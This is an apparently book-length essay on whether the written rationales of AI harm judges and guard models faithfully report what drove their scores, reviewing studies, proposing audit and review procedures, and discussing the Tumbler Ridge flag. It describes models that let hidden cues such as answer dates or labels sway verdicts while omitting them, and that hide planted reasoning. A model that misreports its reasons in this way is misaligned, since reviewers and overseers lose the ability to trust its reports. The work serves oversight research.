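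Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their chains of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to newer models that reason at length before they answer. These models also seldom revealed the cues, even when the cues had clearly influenced their answers, according to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026).

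*The Silent Judge* (2025) applied the idea to AI judges, using false labels for who had written an answer and when. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges with more kinds of label. Each judge chose the better of two answers and gave a short reason. In one experiment, the researchers dated one answer 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each judge chose the first answer when it was dated 2025 rather than 1950, and how many of the judge's reasons mentioned the dates.

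| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Gemini's 1% is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a shift of 9 points suggests the dates didn't change most of its verdicts. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in about half of their rationales on factual answers but hardly ever on creative writing, where the dates influenced them almost as much. So a company that tests its judge's rationales on one kind of text can't assume the result holds for another.

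A cue can also change the rationale without changing the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare two summaries with correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges, and found that the explanations often shifted to fit the label. Similarly, a harm judge might give the painkiller question a 6 with or without a note that the account is new, but mention the user's anonymity only when the note is included.

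As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues have the judge write notes with quotations on each criterion, lock the notes, and then score from the notes alone. This made the judges much less sensitive to labels. They treat that insensitivity as a practical substitute for faithfulness, but a judge that ignores every label may still misreport which words affected its score. A judge that follows a label and says so is faithful, though biased.

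### Deleting the passage the rationale cites

If a rationale cites a passage, an engineer can delete the passage and score the text again. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, ran this test on ARBITER, a guard model that lists the phrases behind each "unsafe" label. They trained one version on each of three datasets. The table shows the average probability of "unsafe" that each version gave to prompts from its own dataset that it had correctly flagged.

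| Dataset | Original prompt | First cited phrase deleted | All cited phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The cited phrases clearly matter to the model. But on WildGuardMix, more than half of the probability remained after the researchers deleted all of them, so the model was also reacting to something the list left out. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), two of the same researchers masked up to three words that a different guard model had marked as unsafe, and that model's classification got worse with each masked word.

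These drops are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. Deleting "nerve agent" from a request for instructions to make one leaves a harmless question, so any competent judge would lower its score, whatever reason it had given before. It would help to compare these drops with those from deleting other phrases of the same length. Wrongly flagged prompts would be even more informative. If deleting "shoot" lowers the bride question's score from 7 to 1, the drop can't come from removing real harm, because the question was already harmless.

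*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores explanations of hate speech verdicts with an unweighted average of four parts, one of which uses deletion. For a text that the model calls hateful, this part is the change in the model's probability after the researchers mask the passages it quoted. The other three parts check whether the explanation states a conclusion, names a protected group, and has parts that agree. If masking the quotations lowers the probability only from 0.9 to 0.6, an explanation that passes the other checks still scores (1 + 0.3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.825, so a high total is not strong evidence of faithfulness.

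Hu and Lee also asked three experts whether the quoted text in 600 explanations had influenced the prediction. The experts saw only the text, the prediction and the explanation, so they could judge whether a quotation ought to matter (its plausibility) but not whether it did. The deletion results are more useful. Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma model often quoted irrelevant passages even though their labels were reasonably accurate, so a company can't assume that an accurate judge gives relevant evidence.

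### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

When a judge reasons before scoring, an engineer can stop it partway and ask for the score, or change a sentence in its reasoning and let it continue. Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. Here are invented results for two judges that wrote the same chain of thought about the painkiller question.

| Reasoning the judge keeps | Judge A | Judge B |
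|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| First half | 6 | 4 |
| All of it | 6 | 6 |
| All of it, but with "the user is a nurse" inserted | 6 | 2 |

Judge A's reasoning has no effect on its score, but it might still be accurate if the judge had factored in the same points before writing anything. Judge B's reasoning does affect its score but may be incomplete. For example, a label on the account could lead the judge to write about suicide rather than a worried parent. The written reasoning would then produce the score of 6 without mentioning the label.

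*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests for a related problem. The researchers plant a thought in a model's reasoning that should make it leave an expected item out of a list, then ask why the item is missing. They sort the replies by whether they disclose the planted thought, invent another reason or evade the question. They conclude that the reasoning affects the output but models don't disclose this. Judges that reason in a separate channel and then write a short rationale for the reviewer may have the same problem, because the rationale may leave out ways the reasoning influenced the score.

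Corrupting a text can also show that its content matters less than its presence. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an AI agent's actions and passes the prediction to the agent. When irrelevant text replaced the predictions, an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.5 points higher for following safety rules but 10.5 points lower for completing tasks. Perhaps any warning makes the agent more cautious, whatever it says. A company that measured only safety would wrongly conclude that the content of the predictions made the agent safer.

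A simpler check is whether the label agrees with the reasoning. ARBITER writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, the best case for calling it unsafe, and a short deliberation, and then gives its label. Two people read 200 of these outputs and found that the deliberation agreed with the label in only about 85%. Some of the other deliberations may have stopped too soon, since the model had just 40 tokens for each, but a reviewer would still be reading a deliberation that doesn't support the label.

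Some guard models write reasoning only on request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents one that learned from ARBITER and can reconstruct a chain of thought. The reconstructions closely resemble ARBITER's reasoning, with a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89. This shows how well the new model imitates ARBITER's reasoning, but the model could do that without reporting how it reached its own label.

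### Predicting other scores from the rationale

If a rationale describes what produced the score, it should help a reader predict the judge's other scores. Suppose a judge scores the painkiller question 6 and writes that "the user gives no reason". A reader would expect a lower score if the user added "I'm a nursing student revising for an exam". If the score stays at 6, the rationale has misled the reader.

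Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the tasks were predictions from a short profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models acted as the readers. They saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

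gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the reduction in errors as a share of the original errors, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contained some information about the model itself, beyond sensible remarks about the case.

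Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations also misled all five readers into making the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue straight, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

The same might not hold for human reviewers reading a harm judge's rationales. If it does, a company could learn something from reading hundreds of them, but it would be risky to rely on any single one to explain how the judge works.

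### How little testing harm judges have had

Researchers have run few of these tests on judges that score prompts for harm. The deletion tests cover some guard models and hate speech classifiers, but they test only the quoted words, not the reasoning around them. Marioriyad and colleagues studied judges that rated the quality of answers, and most of those models are no longer current. Islam and colleagues write that guard models that write out their reasoning generally come without any analysis of whether it is faithful.

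That includes gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's user guide says the model will "tell you why it made the decision it made". OpenAI's evaluation report warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, but doesn't give a rate for it. The report's only hallucination rates come from factual questions that the model answered without internet access, and these are weak evidence of how it reads a policy.

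The warning also concerns correctness more than faithfulness. A reader who looks up the policy can catch an invented rule, but can't tell whether a real rule played any part in the label. Neither document reports a faithfulness test. OpenAI did avoid training the reasoning directly. This removes one training pressure toward presentable reasons in place of real ones, but it is only indirect evidence that the reasons are faithful.

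### Report or argument

Whether an unfaithful rationale is still useful depends on how the company reads it. If the company reads it as a report of how the judge works, the rationale is not useful, because it misstates what the judge reacts to.

A rationale can also be an argument about the case. For the stalking prompt, the rationale might be that the user's ex has blocked them, that they want her new address without her knowledge, and that the policy forbids tracing people who don't want to be found. A reviewer can check the facts against the prompt and the rule against the policy. If they match, the prompt breaches the policy, even if the word "ex" alone produced the judge's score. Likewise, a mathematical proof is valid however the mathematician found it.

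A rationale read this second way, as an argument for the score, keeps most of its value for deciding a single case. But an argument that doesn't also faithfully report what produced the score would probably not meet the requirements of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

The argument supports the label better than the numerical score, unless the policy defines each level of the scale. An argument can also be true but omit a decisive fact. For example, "The user asks for a dangerous dose and gives no reason" may accurately describe the last message but support the wrong verdict if the user mentioned an empty packet and a fourteen-year-old ten messages earlier. ARBITER helps here by presenting arguments for both sides, which gives the reviewer a harmless explanation to check as well.

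The company loses the ability to detect hidden bias. Suppose users of two dialects each send ten prompts that break the policy, and the judge flags nine from one group and five from the other. All 14 flags are correct, and all 14 rationales could be sound. Checking those rationales won't reveal the unfairness, because it lies in the prompts the judge missed, one from the first group and five from the second.

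Comparing rationales can recover part of this. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four hate speech judges on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group each sentence was about. All four judges had balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

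On 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but not every version. For 22 of these, it described the hatred of women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. A reviewer could easily accept one such rationale, since "I really can't stand women like you" does address one person, and the double standard becomes obvious only when the rationales are compared.

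Wang and Song treat the rationales as the judges' stated criteria and do not claim that these criteria caused the scores. That caution seems right. The gap was already visible in the scores, and the rationales described it in words. They seemed to suggest adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. Adding one did not close the gap, so the rationales were a poor guide to what needed fixing.

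The argument reading is also a weak basis for predicting future errors, because even a correct reason may be only one of several. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain decisions made by fixed rules, such as who qualifies for public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused.

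Arunkumar measured whether correct explanations were more likely to cite something the applicant could change to reverse the decision. Correctness predicted this very well when only one reason applied, with an AUC of 0.93 for the smaller open models, but no better than chance when several applied, with an AUC of 0.49 across all 20 models. The models were explaining a rule system's decisions, not their own, but a harm judge can also have two reasons that are each sufficient for a score. Asking for every rule that applied helped nearly all the open models, and a company could easily add the same request to a judge's prompt.

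A rationale is still a good source of guesses about what went wrong. *TRACE* (2026) examines a guard model that wrongly labelled a harmless conversation about finance as unsafe, and concludes from the model's explanation that it confused a general overview of investment products with unqualified financial advice. That may well be right, but the paper assumes the explanation is accurate without testing it. An engineer could test it by replacing the investment products with kitchen appliances and running the guard again. If the label stays "unsafe", the explanation was wrong about the cause, and rewriting the rule on financial advice would probably not fix the error.

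## Whether reasons help reviewers catch wrong judgements

Reviewers rarely have the time or access to rerun a judge, so a rationale is useful to them only if it helps them decide the case they are reviewing. Suppose a judge flags a forty-message conversation and writes, "In message 31, the user asks how to get his ex's new address without her knowing. Rule 6.1 forbids tracing people who don't want to be found."

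The reviewer can check message 31 and see whether rule 6.1 covers the request. They may also find a false premise, such as the judge treating the man asking as real when he is a character in the user's play. They can then file the error under "fiction taken as fact", and once that heading has fifty entries, an engineer knows what to work on next. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes LLM-Mod, a system that highlights the relevant policy clauses so that moderators don't have to match content to a complex set of rules themselves.

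But a rationale helps only if reviewers check it, and some may simply assume that a judge with a reason must be right.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong judgement because a machine made it, while under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. If a judge is wrong about 40 conversations and the reviewer agrees with it on 18 of them, over-reliance is 45%.

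This measure can't show why the reviewer agreed. Some people would have made the same mistake alone, and in a yes-or-no task, someone who guesses at random accepts about half of the AI's wrong answers. A fair test needs a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without the explanation, or sees no answer.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind with 1,626 people recruited online. The participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unassisted person. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

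On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights supporting its answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations added no measurable benefit on this task or the other two, and those written by a person did no better.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The explanations were persuasive either way. On the book reviews, they helped a little even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes.

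Sorting beer reviews differs greatly from deciding whether to close someone's account. The participants had no policy to apply, the texts were short, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which reviewers seldom do. Even so, a company that moderates users can't infer from good average accuracy that its reviewers catch the judge's mistakes.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people over-rely on an AI when checking it takes too much effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it had chosen, and when it was wrong, the path went through a wall.

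The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it, while in a small maze the line saves little effort. But when the researchers wrote the same path out as "left, up, right" and so on, people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did without an explanation.

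In an exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, and a real AI judge can't mark its own errors this clearly. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. A company that rewards reviewers for the number of flags they clear gives them a reason to check less carefully.

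Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation made the answer easy to verify, but not in 21 of the other 24, including one on detecting toxic comments. In the remaining three, the pair did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld sorted results that were already known, so the list illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

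On this view, a rationale can help a reviewer even if it isn't faithful. But a claim such as "the user's tone suggests an obsession" saves no effort, because the reviewer still has to read the conversation and form an opinion.

The maze results also suggest that rationales are more useful for long conversations than for short prompts. Reading a rationale takes about as long as reading a one-line prompt, but in a conversation of forty messages, a pointer to message 31 could save several minutes. Fok and Weld note that for some tasks only one kind of answer is quick to verify. Here, a reviewer can sometimes confirm a breach from one passage but has to read the whole conversation to confirm that it is harmless. A reviewer who reads only message 31 would also miss an innocent explanation in message 12.

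### Professional moderators

Professional moderators may know a policy by heart, unlike crowd workers who learn a task in minutes. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 short posts in three equal blocks. In one block they saw only the post, in another they also saw the rule it supposedly broke, and in the third, coloured tags marked the relevant words, such as the target of the abuse and a dehumanising comparison.

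Showing moderators the general rule had no effect on their speed. The tags saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags, and 92% said they had ignored the general rule or looked at it only when in doubt.

The researchers planted errors to make the system look realistic. One post in ten broke no rule, and another one in ten was hateful but came with a wrong explanation. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either block with explanations, even on the posts with planted errors. This suggests that moderators didn't over-rely on the explanations. The explanations helped moderators reach the same decisions sooner, but didn't help them catch wrong judgements.

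The explanations came from a human-annotated dataset, partly because the best model for producing such tags was right only about half the time. Current language models can probably do better, but a company would need to measure that on its own traffic. The posts were much shorter than most AI conversations. Tags that save a second on a single sentence might save far more time on a long transcript, or they might tempt moderators to skip the untagged parts.

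### Reviewing conversations with AI

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing chatbot traffic. In it, 232 people decided whether conversations between a person and a language model were toxic. The correct answer was the majority vote of a large and varied group of annotators. With each conversation, participants saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators, which could differ from the majority vote. Each participant judged 28 conversations, seven with each of four kinds of help.

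| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| A prediction from a trained model | 48.2% |
| Signals from a general text-analysis method | 48.0% |
| Signals from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

The signals were short written findings about the conversation. Guo and colleagues trained a language model to pick out the ones that would improve on the verdict the participant had already seen. The bare prediction carried at least as much information about the right answer, but it didn't help. People apparently couldn't or wouldn't use a verdict that they couldn't connect to something in the conversation.

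The ComplLLM study is the best evidence here that written information can help reviewers when a verdict alone doesn't. It doesn't show that ordinary rationales help, because a rationale supports the judge's verdict, while ComplLLM's signals add information that an existing verdict doesn't reflect. The gain was also modest. Participants judged an average of 3.5 out of seven conversations correctly without extra help and 4.3 with the signals, which is still too inaccurate for a company to rely on when closing accounts. The participants were not trained moderators, and they predicted a majority's opinion of toxicity instead of applying a written policy.

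A company could apply this idea by asking its judge for evidence that the score doesn't already reflect. For the painkiller question that scored 6, "ten messages earlier, the user mentioned an empty packet and a fourteen-year-old" would help a reviewer much more than another sentence about dangerous doses.

### Arguments for more than one answer

An interface can also present the case for several verdicts and leave the choice to the person. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a single recommendation. The 450 participants reported illegal posts under German criminal law and had to choose the provision each post broke. One group had no AI help. Another saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions.

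Each participant with AI help saw two illegal posts, one with correct help and one with a planted error. The error was a provision that was similar to the right one, too broad, or unrelated to the post. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on several provisions chose the right provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. The advantage was clearest when the wrong provision was similar or too broad, the mistakes a reviewer is most likely to find plausible.

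The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct. But it did not improve the reasons participants wrote in their reports, and sometimes made those reasons worse than the ones written by people working alone. That could matter to a company whose reviewers have to explain to users why it closed their accounts.

The participants were ordinary users filing reports, and each saw only one AI error, so the study can't show how reviewers would behave after a thousand flags. Bansal and colleagues had also shown people evidence for the two most likely answers, sometimes only when the AI was unsure, and found no significant gain in accuracy. The results may differ because choosing between legal provisions is harder than sorting reviews, so the arguments save more work. A company could reserve two-sided rationales like ARBITER's for borderline scores, where the extra reading is most likely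 to change a decision.

Replacing the human reviewer with a second model may bring the opposite problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models made 4,551 judgements about whether other systems' work complied with rules. Detailed records of how the work was done made some of the models confidently reject correct work, but didn't make the models miss errors. A company therefore can't use a model to predict how a new rationale format will affect its human reviewers.

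### An audit that marks the score and the reason separately

Most audits of a judge check only whether the score was right. Suppose auditors instead take 100 random flags, decide from the transcript and policy what each score should have been, and only then read the rationale and grade it too. The results here are invented.

| | Right reason | Wrong reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right score | 60 | 15 | 75 |
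| Wrong score | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Of the 100 flags, 75 had the right score, but only 60 also had the right reason. An ordinary audit, which checks only the scores, would have counted the 15 with a right score but a wrong reason as successes.

The 60 flags in the top left need no correction, but they are still useful as test cases because a new version of the judge should also get them right.

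The 15 flags with a right score and a wrong reason suggest that the judge may score other prompts wrongly. For example, it might correctly score the stalking prompt 7 but write that the user has threatened his ex, which he hasn't. The team should check how the judge handles other messages about former partners, and revise its instructions or training examples if it keeps reporting threats that nobody made. Until then, nobody should copy the judge's reasons into notices to users, because the company would accuse people of things they didn't do.

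In 5 of the flags, the judge described the conversation accurately but gave it the wrong score. For example, "The user asks for a dangerous dose and gives no reason" might be accurate, but the score is 9 when the policy would justify a 4. The likely faults are vague definitions of the levels or a poor rule for extracting the number. If the auditors struggle to explain why the score should be 4, they should rewrite the policy first.

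The 20 flags that are wrong on both counts are worth sorting by cause. If the judge attributed a character's words or a quotation to the user in 11 of them, one instruction about who is speaking could fix more than half. An engineer should confirm the cause with an edit test before changing anything.

In the table, the score is right in 60 of 65 cases (92%) when the reason is right, and in 15 of 35 (43%) when the reason is wrong. A reviewer who finds a wrong reason should therefore read the conversation more carefully, but dismissing every such flag would discard a fifth of the correct ones.

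These figures are rough because they come from 100 flags. The true accuracy of the scores could plausibly be from 66% to 82%, and the 5 could represent from 2% to 11% of flags. For a rare harm, where most flags are false, the number in the bottom row would be far larger.

Auditors need a strict rule for what counts as a right reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) offers one, from a test in which a judge compares a correct answer with one that contains a known error. The judge's reason counts as right only if it identifies that error. Calling one answer "more accurate" or pointing to a different error is not enough. Under the same rule, "this conversation may be unsafe" would count as a wrong reason from a harm judge, even though it is hard to disagree with.

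Having another language model mark the reasons would be cheaper, but asking it a general question about correctness doesn't work well. Arunkumar asked three models to rate explanations of refused requests from 1 to 5. The models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness, and these ratings barely distinguished accurate explanations from inaccurate ones (AUCs of 0.54 to 0.56). One model reached an AUC of about 0.97 when asked a more concrete question, whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would reverse the decision.

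Arunkumar could check those answers against fixed rules, but a harm policy seldom has such rules. A company that wants a model to fill in the reason column should ask it narrow questions, such as whether the user made the threat that the rationale describes, and compare a sample of its marks with marks made by people.

### A review procedure

Reviewers should label each flag before they see the judge's score or rationale. This prevents the rationale from influencing their first reading and lets the company measure how it affects their labels. In an invented example, reviewers label 200 flags before and after reading the rationale, and the judge is wrong about 40 of them.

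| | Before the rationale | After the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the 160 right judgements | 128 | 148 |
| Agrees with the 40 wrong judgements | 10 | 18 |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 79% | 85% |

The rationales seem to help overall, raising accuracy by six points, but they also seem to make reviewers agree with more of the judge's mistakes (45%, up from 25%), each of which concerns a harmless user. The company may accept that when the result is a banner with a helpline number, but not when it is a closed account. Some of the change could come from looking twice, so a few reviewers should take their second look without the rationale for comparison.

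Having reviewers label a prompt before they see the AI's judgement takes time, so it may be enough to require this for a random share of flags and for all serious actions. It can also make reviewers too reluctant to accept correct judgements. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an earlier study that forced people to think before using the AI's advice, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. People then accepted less of the wrong advice, but also less of the right advice.

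Every decision needs a record of the policy, judge model, instructions and threshold in force at the time. Suppose the judge flags a conversation in January, the company relaxes the rule in February, and a reviewer clears the flag in March. This looks like an error by the judge unless the team can check the record and see that the flag was right under the old rule. The record also lets the team rerun the same version to investigate.

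The judge should also quote its evidence and link each quotation to its place in the transcript, as Presto's design for screening customer calls does. The review screen should open at the quoted message and show several earlier messages, because a quotation can lose its context.

Reviewers also need a sample of unflagged traffic to find what the judge misses. Presto proposes a daily sample of 1% to 2% of calls, or 100 to 200 transcripts, spread over the whole range of scores. The plan adds calls that score within five points of the cut-offs for the top two severity bands, and calls on which the system and another judge disagree. These additions matter most for rare harms, which a small random sample seldom contains. If the company mixes the sample into the ordinary queue without marking it, reviewers can't assume that everything they open is a suspected breach.

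Presto's plan also includes a reference set of 200 to 500 transcripts, which two experts label separately before resolving any disagreements. The company can run every new judge on this set and compare the results with earlier ones. It should update the set from time to time, since a judge that keeps doing well on the same transcripts may miss new kinds of misuse.

Finally, the company should track decisions that a second reviewer or appeals staff later overturn, and record the cause each time. If overturned flags cluster under one rule or in one language, the team knows where to look. The overall rate is harder to interpret. If reviewers overturn only 2% of flags but their first labels disagree with the judge on 20%, they are probably deferring to the judge. Appeals also miss some mistakes, because many users never appeal and those with silent flags can't.

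The notes explaining these decisions also need care, because a note like "Agree with AI" doesn't give the next reader a reason for the decision. The survey of abuse detection suggests using language models to check moderators' written decisions for vague criticism or misunderstandings of the content, which would at least catch notes like that one.

### The Tumbler Ridge flag

Even when a flag is right and reviewers understand the reason for it, they may face a harder decision about what to do. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (Global News, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed that in June 2025 it had identified an account linked to the shooter and banned it for violating its usage policy. The company had considered telling the police but decided against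 it. Canada's national police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

Citing the Wall Street Journal and its anonymous sources, Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that an automated review system flagged posts describing scenarios of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Some facts about the conversations are still in dispute. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers a magazine article from September that makes further allegations without describing its sources.

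The flag brought the account to people's attention, and they then had to decide whether to ban it and whether to call the police. OpenAI could ban the account for breaching its policy, but it would call the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI judged that the account met only the standard for a ban. It told CityNews that it tries not to over-enforce because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

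A rationale could have directed staff to the most alarming passages, but a conversation may contain little evidence of whether an attack is imminent. Other people had other relevant information. Castanet reports that police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and that the shooter's online footprint included a simulated mall shooting made on the gaming platform Roblox. A judge that reads only ChatGPT conversations can't include such facts in its rationale.

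The outcome alone doesn't prove that OpenAI's standard was wrong, because the staff couldn't have known it in June. To assess the standard fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming and what their owners went on to do. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such users would commit an attack. By the cost rule for thresholds, referring all of them is justified if a missed attack is more than 999 times as bad as a needless referral. Many people would say that it is, especially if the police can make discreet enquiries before visiting the user. But a referral doesn't always prevent an attack, which weakens the case for referring, and nobody outside the company can check whether 1 in 1,000 is the right figure.

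A company can at least record why it decided not to refer someone and what new information would change that decision. If the same person opens another account, or the police ask about them, the next reviewer can start from that record.
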